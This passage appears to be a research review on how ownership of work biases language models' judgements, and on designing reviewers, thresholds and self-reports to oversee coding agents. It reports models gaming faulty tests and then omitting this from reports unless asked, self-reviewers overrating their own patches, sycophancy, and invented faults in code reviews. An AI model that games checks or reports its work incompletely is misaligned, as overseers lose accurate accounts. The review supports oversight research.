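The model under test judges each record twice, in separate requests that differ only in the system prompt. For the coding record, one prompt describes the model as the second agent and the work as "performed by YOU". The other describes the model as a reviewer of work by "ANOTHER agent". In both cases, the model must classify the main cause as internal (the agent's own fault) or external (the request or the circumstances). The prompt therefore assigns authorship while the records stay the same, although GPT-5.1 had written the records it later judged.

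The two answers can combine in four ways. The model may blame the agent in both roles, or circumstances in both. It may blame circumstances as the actor and the agent as the auditor, which is the asymmetry. Or it may do the reverse. The table shows how often the model's answer depended on its role:

| Model | Asymmetry, human partner | Reverse, human partner | Asymmetry, agent partner | Reverse, agent partner |
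|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| QwQ-32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |

If the models were just inconsistent, both kinds of change would be about equally common. Subtracting one from the other gives the effect of the role on how often the model blamed the agent. With another agent as partner, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent 20 percentage points more often as auditor than as actor, and DeepSeek-V3.2 23 points more often. With a human partner, the difference was 4 points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The 4-point difference comes from only six records and could be due to chance.

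When the partner was human, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles in 94 of the 100 records, which left it little room to shift blame. When the partner was an agent, it did so in 42. Li and colleagues note that the more advanced models tend to fault the agent rather than the user, but they leave the reason open. One possible reason is training that rewards deference to users, and another is how the records were written. The instructions for the human-agent records asked for a user whose request looks normal and an agent whose answer is literally correct but useless for what the user wanted. Many people would blame the agent in that case too. The records have no right answer, so we can't tell whether 94% is too high.

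It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to ownership, because a model told to review work may look harder for mistakes, whoever made them. Two more prompts would help separate the effect of ownership from that of the reviewer role. One would make the model a reviewer of its own work, and the other would attribute the work to another agent without making the model a reviewer.

All 200 records describe failures, and Malle found the asymmetry in people for bad events. In an older test, Malberg and colleagues gave the model the role of either actor or observer in a controversial action and asked it to choose between explanations based on character and explanations based on the situation. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on their scale from −1 to 1, a small effect in the same direction as in people.

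### Training a model to reach one verdict

To train the asymmetry out of models, Li and colleagues needed failures with a known cause. They used a system that first retrieves evidence, such as parts of a financial report or descriptions of database tables, and then has an agent work out the answer to a question. The cause of a failure is external to the agent if necessary evidence is missing, and internal if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong.

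For each case, GPT-5.1 wrote two examples of three-step reasoning. The first step states the reaction expected from the role. An actor complains that the material was incomplete, and a reviewer calls the answer careless. In the second step, the writer checks that reaction against the evidence. The third step gives a verdict and an action, such as searching again or revising the answer. The two examples start from opposite positions but must end with the same verdict.

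The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate these examples. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for following the format, naming the right cause and giving the right answer. They call the result ReTAS. The table compares it with the original model, first with role prompts alone and then with an added instruction to reason in the three steps:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right cause, finance | Asymmetry, finance | Right cause, databases | Asymmetry, databases |
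|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompts only | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Role prompts and three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The trained model also scored higher on the original questions, rising from 62.5 to 72.1 on finance and from 55.1 to 63.5 on databases. The improvement in the asymmetry is harder to judge, because part of the initial 22% may come from the model following an instruction to be defensive. The role prompts in this comparison cast the model as a defensive actor or a critical observer, whereas the prompt for the coding record only said whose work it was.

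ReTAS's verdict still changed with its role in 12.4% of finance cases and 21.9% of database cases. In fewer than half of those cases, it excused itself as the actor but blamed the actor as the auditor. Training removed much of its tendency to excuse itself but left considerable inconsistency between roles.

When the researchers dropped the reward for naming the right cause, the asymmetry was 16.8% on the finance cases and 27.2% on the database cases. It was 12.4% and 10.6% for a model that had only imitated the examples, with no reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers but not correct diagnoses seems to have brought back some of the blame-shifting.

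The training carried over to new material. ReTAS, trained only on finance cases, showed the asymmetry in 11% of the ambiguous records with an agent partner, compared with 29% for Qwen3-4B in the original test. ReTAS also blamed the agent less often when the partner was human.

The three steps helped less in a sales game, where Li and colleagues used them to prompt a seller whose buyer was a stronger model. Without any reflection between rounds, the seller made a total profit of $157. Adding a reviewer to discuss responsibility for a poor round with the seller cut the profit to $135. When the seller and reviewer both worked through the three steps, the profit was $168, but the seller made nearly as much, $164, by reflecting alone.

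### Credit and blame after a joint decision

A model could also be biased about its successes. Malberg and colleagues tested for this by telling models that they had failed or succeeded at a task, then asking how much internal factors explained their performance. GPT-4o scored 0.59, roughly the score it would get by answering 2.5 out of 7 after a failure and 6 after a success. This is a large difference, but the test had no condition in which someone else did the task, so a model may attribute success to internal factors more than it does failure, no matter who did the task.

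*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares self-credit with self-blame in a game whose outcome two players affect equally. The players look for food along a path with nine locations. Locations further along yield more food, but a predator is more likely to attack there. Each player picks a location, the pair goes to the midpoint between their choices, and the two share the gains or losses. After each of 60 rounds, each player states its own share of the credit for a harvest or the blame for an attack, from 0 to 1.

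The researchers ran 400 pairs of agents, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. The prompt described each agent as cautious, neutral or keen on risk. They compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

Unlike most tests of blame, this design provides a standard of accuracy. The true shares in each round must add up to 1, so if all players judged accurately, the average share would be 0.5 for both credit and blame. People claimed 0.081 more of the credit than of the blame on average. The agents showed the same bias to a lesser degree, with a gap of 0.031.

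The agents also accepted less of the blame for a risky choice than people did, although their overall gap was smaller. A player who goes further along the path than its partner pulls the pair towards both the food and the predator. People took more responsibility when they had done this, especially after an attack. Each extra step added 0.066 to their share of the blame and 0.042 to their share of the credit. For the agents, each extra step added 0.036 to the blame and 0.049 to the credit.

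In people, a larger gap was associated with less concern for the partner's winnings. Okada and colleagues found no reliable link between the two in the agents after controlling for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will treat its partner. Since every agent was the same model with a different description, the result may not hold for other models.

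### Investing after bad results

Tests of escalation of commitment examine what someone decides next, rather than how they explain their last decision. They usually follow Staw's experiment with business students and a failing division. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapts that experiment for o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

In the first of their four studies, the model plays a financial executive who gives $10 million for research to one of two company divisions. The prompt then reports good or bad results over the next five years, and the model divides another $20 million between the divisions. In the comparison condition, it plays a newly hired executive whose predecessor made the first investment. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment, averaged over 500 runs in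 each cell:

| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave the division well under half of the money in both conditions. It gave $0.53 million less when it had chosen the division itself, which is the opposite of escalation. This difference is reliable but is under 3% of the budget. After good results, the conditions did not clearly differ.

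The conditions differed in pressure as well as responsibility. When the model had made the first investment, the prompt added that senior management was watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgement. The new executive faced no such pressure. Such a warning could make any decision-maker quicker to withdraw money from a failing division.

The two conditions may also have differed in which division was chosen. The model picked its own division after reading ten years of financial data, while the experimenters picked the predecessor's at random. If o4-mini nearly always preferred the same division, the top row of the table would mostly cover that division, while the bottom row would cover both. A matched test would first let the model choose, then start a new conversation in which a predecessor had made the same choice.

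The model may also have recognised this famous experiment and avoided a mistake that it would still make in a coding project.

### Advisers, peers and a character with a stake

In the second study by Barkett and colleagues, the model acted as an adviser. A vice-president had already invested in one of two divisions and now proposed either to invest there again or to move the money to the other. In 500 runs, the model never supported investing more in the first division when the earlier investment had gone badly.

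The other conditions cast doubt on whether that was sound judgement. After the same bad results, the model supported moving the money in only 12.6% of runs. After good results, it supported further investment in the successful division in 5.6% of runs and moving money away from it in 85.8%. Yet in the first study, it gave successful divisions about 70% of the money. Something in the wording of the plans may have led it to oppose them, or the coding of its replies may contain an error. Either way, the model was never responsible for the first investment in this study, so the results can't show an effect of responsibility.

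In the third study, after bad results, two agents discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. When a vice-president made the decision and an assistant advised, the reported rate of escalation was 46.2%. When the two decided as peers, it was 99.2% (249 of 251 runs). Barkett and colleagues conclude that agents who decide together may reinforce a bad decision instead of correcting it.

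These two rates conflict with other figures in the paper. They imply that 364 of the 500 runs ended in escalation, so one would expect about 182 in each arrangement if the arrangement made no difference. The paper gives the expected number as 68, which is half of the 136 runs that did not end in escalation. This could be a slip in one sentence, but it could also mean that the labels are reversed, in which case the peers escalated in under 1% of runs. The paper's discussion adds to the doubt by listing the third study among those in which the model behaved rationally. A column that should show the average share given to one division also repeats the escalation rates, which do not fit the overall average of 48.7%. Until someone reruns the study or checks its data, the 99.2% rate is weak evidence.

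Even if the rates are right, they measure the effect of sharing a decision. Both arrangements presented the first investment as the agents' responsibility, so the comparison does not include a case where someone else made it.

The fourth study gave the model much more personal reasons to keep investing. The model played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while a rival division gained ground. The character was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay and might lose the job, and the decision would shape the character's legacy. On average, the model gave the declining division 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in nearly every run.

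This study had no control condition. The researchers compared the average with an even split, but an executive with no attachment to either division might not choose an even split. The declining division might be larger or need research more. A control would keep the same two divisions and figures but remove the character's history with them.

The character also held stock options tied to the declining division, so supporting it could protect money the character needed for legal costs and college fees. An executive with no attachment to past decisions might make the same allocation out of self-interest. To separate the two motives, the experimenters could tie the options to the rival division instead. If the model still favoured the declining division, attachment would be a better explanation than self-interest. The experimenters could also leave the options unchanged and say that a predecessor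 had championed the declining division. If the model favoured it just as much, the character's own history of support would not be the cause.

The answers are also oddly distributed. The median and lower quartile are both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and maximum are both 83.60%, so at least half of the 2,000 runs gave one of these two figures. The repetition of such precise figures suggests that the model may have calculated the split from numbers in the scenario, and it makes the runs much less informative than 2,000 independent decisions.

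### Continuing someone else's failed work

Malberg and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test, which kept the failed decision the same and changed only whether the prompt attributed it to the model or to someone else. The prompt described the past decision, gave evidence that it should have been different, and asked how likely the model was to change it. GPT-4o scored 0.12, a small effect in the direction of escalation. It would get about that score if it gave a 50% chance of changing its own decision and a 57% chance of changing someone else's.

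In November 2026, Xiao and Yu tested this question on ten much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). They measured the agents' next actions rather than their stated intentions. Each agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents about invented people and events. The answer required four linked facts, and the agent could make up to 12 searches or document requests.

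Before the agent started, the researchers gave it a record of earlier work. In one condition, the record contained ten steps of an unproductive line of search. In another, it contained ten neutral steps with the same structure and length. The researchers then checked whether the agent switched to a productive approach, defined as at least one search that returned mostly useful documents.

A record of failed work made some agents less likely to switch than a neutral record did. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 17.4 for GLM-5, 15.0 for Claude Opus 5 and 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while MiniMax M2.5 showed none. The two records were equally long, so length can't explain these drops. Fable 5 did not take this part of the test because its safety system blocks invented records of tool use.

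But in a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical earlier work as either the agent's own or someone else's, and found no detectable difference in how often the agents switched. The rates differed by 3 points or less for nine of the ten models. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points more often when the failed work was described as its own, which is the opposite of escalation, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The agents that stayed on a dead end seem to have been following the record of earlier work, so an agent that inherits someone else's failed search may be just as likely to get stuck.

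This result doesn't prove that ownership never matters, for two reasons. First, most of the models switched in nearly every case after a neutral record and in most cases after a dead end, which leaves limited room for ownership to reduce switching. Second, the researchers changed only the statement of whose work it was and kept the transcript format the same. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements affected risk ratings much less than moving the item into the model's own turn did. Agents might react differently if the failed steps appeared in their own turns in one condition and in a user's message in the other.

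Models can also persist too long without any sign that ownership is the reason. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a game in which players fill fishing nets with three kinds of sea animal. Each round, they accept an offer of animals and can keep working on the current net or switch to another. People tend to stay with a net longer than they should, and GPT-5 did so more than people. When it switched, it picked the best alternative as efficiently as they did, but it switched too seldom and so filled fewer nets on average. Players always continue or abandon their own goals in this game. A version in which GPT-5 took over another player's half-filled net would show whether it mattered who had started it.

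Tests of sunk cost also leave out the owner. Bose found that gpt-oss-120B still showed no sunk-cost effect when the prompt described it as agreeable or as sceptical. Bose also cites a test of eight other models in which the effect was weak or negligible. So GPT-5's persistence in the fishing game doesn't reflect a general tendency of language models to be swayed by sunk costs. It may depend on the model, or on whether the model has to work out the value of switching during play or can read it in the prompt.

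### Buying and selling prices

Besides making a model responsible for a decision, a prompt can tell it that it owns an object, much as experiments on the endowment effect gave people mugs. Tests on models have found the effect, almost no effect, and the reverse effect.

In the earliest of these studies, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to imagine a collector who has owned a rare coin for two years, has just found an identical one, and must give one to a museum. GPT-3.5 kept the coin the collector had owned longer in 37 of 40 trials, and people did so in 34 of 40. GPT-3.5's most common reason was sentimental value.

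The collector owns both coins, so the test concerns how long someone has owned a thing rather than whether they own it. GPT-3.5 could also have learned to give a sentimental answer from stories about collectors. Suri and colleagues chose this design because the model tended not to answer questions about money. A year later, Malberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o for buying and selling prices, and it scored 0.06, which is close to no effect.

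Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues reported the opposite of the human effect in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026). They asked small open models to price everyday objects such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one prompt, they told the model it had just been given the object and asked for the minimum price it would accept. In the other, they told the model it did not own the object and asked for the maximum it would pay. Every model they tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices on average. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, the average selling price was $5.17 and the average buying price was $7.89.

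If the model traded at these prices, it would lose money, because a trader could sell it a mug for $7.50 and buy the mug back for $5.50, making $2 each time. Prompts and internal adjustments meant to make Qwen3-4B sad or disgusted changed its prices, but its selling price stayed below its buying price.

Tak and colleagues first tested whether the model interpreted selling as wanting to get rid of the object. One prompt said this explicitly, while another said that the object was a gift and someone else had asked to buy it. The average selling price was $3.84 when the model wanted to get rid of the object and $4.13 when a buyer approached it. The small difference is in the expected direction, but both prices were below the original $5.17, so this interpretation can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful default to a fair price and don't bargain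 for themselves.

The words "minimum" and "maximum" could produce the same pattern without any effect of ownership. Suppose a model has learned that a plain mug sells for between $5 and $8. It might give $5 when asked for a minimum price and $8 when asked for a maximum. Those answers would match a helpful trader's, even if the model was only reporting the range of shop prices.

To separate ownership from these explanations, the experimenter could offer the model a choice between receiving a mug and receiving various amounts of money, and find the amount at which it switches from the mug to the money. The model would not own the mug or be buying or selling anything. The experimenter could then tell the model that it already has the mug and offer to exchange it for the same amounts. If the model switched at a higher amount when it already had the mug, that would be an endowment effect, even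 if its selling prices are low.

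## Assigning roles and arranging reviews in agent systems

A developer who wants a coding agent to check its own patches has to choose a reviewer, the information and instructions it receives, and the rating a patch needs for approval. Besides ownership effects, the developer has to consider the cost of reviews and how often good patches are rejected, since a reviewer that never approves a bad patch is of little use if it rejects most of the good ones.

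### Choosing the reviewer

The simplest reviewer is the model that wrote the patch, but it may repeat its mistakes, such as misreading the bug report, even in a new conversation. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attempted 100 hard programming tasks, and a separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability that each patch worked. These reviewers overrated the patches. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73%, but 35% of its patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and achieved 27%.

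A model from another developer is less likely to share the author's blind spots. It is also safer than a smaller model from the author's family, because some judges favour their whole family. But it may still be too generous. In the same study, every pairing of judge and author produced estimates that were too high. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than those of another family, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches did work more often, which accounts for part of both gaps. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, found that judges as a group ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, but that an Opus model scored its own more harshly.

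Adding more models doesn't help much if they all err in the same direction. When Kaddour and colleagues asked all three models to predict success before any work began, the models agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

People are the slowest and most expensive reviewers, so a developer might send them only the patches that a model gives a low chance of passing. A random sample of approved patches should go to them too. In the ordinary reviews, 72% of failing patches were given at least a 70% chance of passing, so most failing patches would never have reached a person without such a sample.

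An engineer at Anthropic has described building a separate reviewer for long coding projects, around the time the company released Claude Opus 4.6. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was mediocre. Having a second Claude agent do the grading didn't remove the leniency, but the engineer found it much easier to make the reviewer sceptical than to make the coding agent critical of its own work. The reviewer clicked through the running application as a user would and reported bugs to the coding agent.

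In one comparison, a single agent built a video-game maker whose games didn't respond to the controls, and the full system built one that worked. The full system cost over 20 times as much, partly because it also had a planning agent and attempted a much larger product. With the more capable Opus 4.6, the engineer cut the evaluator back to a single check at the end, and judged the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably alone.

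### Choosing what the reviewer sees

Asking for a review in a follow-up question takes little compute, but it leaves the patch in the model's own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found the largest loss of accuracy. A review in a new conversation need not take much more. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that a session that produces a piece of work often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while a review of the finished work takes about 5,000.

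That paper also tested how much the reviewer should know. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, documents and scripts that contained 150 planted errors. The F1 score combines the share of errors that the reviewer found with the share of its complaints that were correct:

| What the reviewer saw | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 28.3% | 27.1% |
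| The finished work and the original request | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and a first review | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows is statistically reliable. The first version of the paper included claims of wider advantages for a new session, but the corrected version omits them after the exclusion of a run with unverifiable records. On this evidence, a new session is the better place for a second review, but it may not be better than a single follow-up question. The test may also understate the benefit of a new session, because the model was judging errors planted by the experimenter rather than its own.

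A new conversation can also remove information that the reviewer needs. For example, a reviewer that receives only the forwarded contract has no record that the email assistant looked up the address and found that it belonged to the company's auditor. The developer can avoid this by passing on the original request and the lookup result but leaving out the assistant's argument for its decision. This requires extra software to extract the right records from the transcript, and the choice of records can mislead the reviewer.

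Giving reviewers the original request didn't improve their reviews in *Cross-Context Review*, but many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions that a reviewer could find without it. A patch that correctly solves the wrong problem would better test whether seeing the request helps.

### Long tasks and summarised transcripts

When an agent's transcript grows too long, its software replaces the older part with a summary. This step, called compaction, can change who appears to have done the work. In *RECAP* (2026), the agent writes a summary "for another agent", and the software returns it in a user message, keeping only the latest action and its result. Almost none of the agent's earlier work then remains in the assistant turns. This might make later reviews less lenient, or the agent might still favor decisions that it can read in the summary.

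No published test appears to settle this. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) has 200 long tasks with summarised transcripts, but it measures whether agents can finish the tasks, not how they judge their earlier work.

Summaries cause another problem for reviewers. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. For example, the prompt in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, asks for what remains to be done. The summary then mixes facts from the agent's tools with plans the summarising model made up, and the agent can no longer tell them apart. In one widely used system, 67.7% of the items listed as unfinished work had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. This is an upper bound, because the automatic check sometimes missed a source.

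Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary. Tool outputs supported only four of those entries. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary included a plan to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found. A reviewer who read only the summary would have approved the message. Removing unsupported entries raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and task set. Giving reviewers the original request and the raw tool outputs would be safer still.

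### Saying who wrote the work

It is usually safest not to tell a reviewer who wrote the work, because even a true label can distort the review. The authorship labels that Chae and colleagues attached to story ideas shifted scores on all four criteria by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

Telling a model that another model wrote its patch might reduce its leniency when it rates the patch in a follow-up question, since Gemma stopped favouring its visible answer about latitudes when the prompt credited another model. Khullar and colleagues tried "another model wrote this", "objectively judge this" and "judge this fairly" in their neutral prompt, and the ratings barely changed, but the patch was already in the user turn, so there was little leniency to remove. Even if crediting another model worked in a follow-up question, the claim would be false, and it could lower the ratings of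 good patches too.

Authorship also matters when the reviewer's objections go back to the agent. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models an argument against their answer. On average, the models changed their answer 7.1 percentage points more often when told that they had produced the argument themselves in an earlier session than when given the same argument with no source. All seven models showed this increase. If an agent should weigh an objection on its merits, it is better not to tell the agent that its own model raised it.

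### Asking for objectivity, or consulting a blinded copy

A simpler option would be to keep the follow-up question and add "be objective". Li and colleagues, who trained a small model to blame the same cause in either role, write that this instruction typically produces defensive justifications and that forcing the opposite view produces groundless self-blame. They report no test of "be objective" in their main results, but they do compare reflection from one viewpoint with prompts that cast the model as both a defensive actor and a critical observer. Using both roles changed the accuracy of three models' diagnoses by between −0.9 and +7.9 percentage points, so the extra role didn't always improve accuracy.

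There is better evidence from a study of other biases. In January 2026, Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can answer as if it didn't know something. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and in a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows how far the answers moved, on average, from the model's answer to the blinded version:

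| What the prompt added to the full version | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| An instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A blinded rewrite in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The shifts are in log-odds of answering yes, so a shift of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of yes into 79%, and 3.85 would turn it into 98%. The added instructions mostly reduced the models' average favouritism towards particular groups but moved individual answers further from the blinded answers. Even the blinded rewrite failed while the original details remained in the conversation. Pasting a patch again and asking the model to forget having written it might fail for the same reason.

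Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself, a method they call *self-blinding*. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in only 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%, and a third of GPT-4.1's requests still revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. The researchers therefore removed these details themselves and showed each model its copy's answer. Both models usually adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than with no intervention, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

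The method worked less well against sycophancy. In 60 disputes, the models read both sides' accounts and judged who was right, and they tended to side with the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party instead. When GPT-4.1 saw the answer of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's, it followed that answer 83% of the time if the answer favoured the user and 76% if it didn't. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A developer can prevent a model from selectively following the copy's answer by making that answer final.

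The study did not test authorship, and both models are now old. For a patch, self-blinding amounts to a review in a new conversation, with the same extra cost and delay. It can hide the position and any statement of authorship from the reviewer, but not the style of the code.

### Choosing the reviewer's role

Another option is to call the agent an adviser and leave the decision to someone else, but there is little evidence for this. Barkett and colleagues cast o4-mini as an adviser, but they never gave it the same plans in the role of decision-maker. Casting models as auditors makes them more willing to fault an agent's work, by as much as 26 percentage points, but they may just be harsher on good and bad work alike.

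The case is stronger for telling the reviewer to find faults. Kaddour and colleagues compared an ordinary review with one where they told the agent to look for bugs before estimating whether the patch worked. In one task, a failing patch added a missing identifier to a list of fields to retrieve. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, while the fault-finding reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the field and gave it 25%.

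Across all the tasks, the share of failing patches with an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The average gap between estimated and actual success rates fell from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, little of this improvement came from finding bugs. The new instruction lowered its estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so the model was no better at telling them apart. Rescaling the original estimates to match past results narrowed the gap much more, to 1 point, at no extra cost per review. But the rescaled estimates would be close to 35% for almost every patch, which is accurate on average, though of little use for deciding which patches to merge. Estimates from Claude and Gemini fell more for failing patches than for working ones, which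 suggests that these models did find real faults, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

### When the reviewer rejects sound work

Pushing a reviewer to find problems can lead it to invent them. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a program should do, together with either a correct program or a buggy one. The models had to say whether the program met the description, without running it. Some prompts also asked for an explanation, or for an explanation and a fix. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems:

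| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o approved no buggy programs, compared with 4 when it gave only a verdict, but it rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43. The model gave its verdict before its explanation, so it couldn't use the explanation to reach the verdict. Perhaps the request to explain what is wrong implied that the program had a bug.

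Across all the problem sets, the model claimed a logic error in the program in nearly half of its explanations for these mistaken rejections, and in 14.1% it relied on a requirement it had added itself. Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the reviewer's fix through the same tests, so that an objection counts only if the tests confirm it. A developer without tests could require the reviewer to supply an input on which the program fails.

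The evaluator at Anthropic, by contrast, was too lenient at first. It found real problems, reasoned that they weren't serious, and approved the work. The engineer corrected this over several rounds by reading its logs for verdicts that differed from the engineer's own and rewriting the prompt. Telling a reviewer to be stricter would have helped here but done harm with GPT-4o, so developers need to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections before changing a reviewer's role.

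### Setting the approval threshold

The evaluator at Anthropic failed any work that scored below the minimum set for any criterion. Such minimums can't be more reliable than the examples used to set them.

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent rates the risk of its own patches from 0 to 10 in reply to a follow-up question, and the software blocks any patch rated 5 or more. The developer chose that threshold because it blocked 95 of 100 bad patches in testing, but other models had written those patches. When the agent reviews 100 bad patches of its own, the same threshold blocks only 80, so 20 get through instead of 5.

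The developer can find this out before release. The agent first attempts tasks whose tests show which patches fail, and the developer saves the patches with their full transcripts. The agent then reviews them in exactly the format that the finished system will use, and again in a new conversation. It also reviews working patches, because blocking everything would catch every bad one. The results might be:

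| Author of the patches | Format | Blocks ratings from | Bad patches blocked | Good patches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | Follow-up question | 5 | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| The agent | Follow-up question | 5 | 80 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| The agent | New conversation | 5 | 94 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| The agent | Follow-up question | 3 | 95 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The agent catches 94 of its own bad patches when it reviews them in a new conversation, so the follow-up format causes most of the misses. If it had caught only about 80 in the new conversation as well, it would have more trouble spotting its own mistakes in any format, and using a different reviewer would be the better fix.

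Lowering the threshold to 3 also catches most of the bad patches, but it blocks more good ones. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 patches a month, 200 of them bad. Reviews in a new conversation would let 12 bad patches through and block 80 good ones, while follow-up questions with the lower threshold would let 10 bad patches through and block 240 good ones.

The test needs enough bad patches. Blocking 80 of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 71% and 87%, clearly below 95%. Blocking 16 of 20 is compatible with anything from 58% to 92%, so a developer could easily mistake a serious loss for bad luck. If a capable agent produces few failures on ordinary tasks, harder tasks will produce more. The threshold also needs retesting whenever the model, prompt or compaction method changes.

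### Asking the agent to report on itself

Asking a model a follow-up question about its own conduct can be useful even if the model judges itself leniently. The main example is OpenAI's *confessions*, which are separately rewarded reports that models give on their own conduct. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), models trained to confess seldom failed to report misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests. The paper also notes that this training could in theory make a model worse at its tasks, because it changes the same weights that the model uses for its work. The paper's own method instead puts the honest reporter in a separate set of weights that is switched off while the model works.

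Models can also be candid without a confession if someone asks what they did. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with faulty tests that no correct solution could pass. In 55 runs, a model passed anyway by writing code to fit the faulty test. When asked in the same conversation for a final report on what it had changed and why, the model admitted this every time. When nobody asked, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 didn't mention it in any of their 52 cases.

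These models described a change, whereas the models in Khullar and colleagues' tests judged how good or risky their work was. A model may well describe a shortcut accurately and still consider the result acceptable. The 55 shortcuts were also plainly visible in the code, so the finding is weak evidence about misbehaviour that a model has tried to hide.

Models may lose this candour with further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding correct answers but not honest reports of failure. The share of puzzles it solved varied only from 34% to 49% between runs, but the share of failures it admitted varied from 26% to 90%. The reward didn't depend on whether the model reported its failures, so tiny numerical differences were enough to change whether it did. Its use of a polite phrase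 varied just as widely until the researchers trained it to use the phrase after a specific marker, and then almost every run learned the rule. This supports rewarding honest reports directly, as OpenAI does.

Models are less reliable about why they did something. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asked eleven leading models whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Their accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 66%. Training on this task raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 49% to 86%. Fluent self-criticism is also not a sign of good judgement. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical of six models when explaining its mistakes, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

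A developer can therefore ask the agent for a factual account of what it changed, which commands it ran and which tests failed, and have a reviewer in a new conversation judge the work. In Ghosh's tests, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewer that read only the final reports identified all 55 shortcuts, most of which the same model had taken. The reviewer still needs the patch and the tool outputs, because it can't tell from a report alone what the agent left out.
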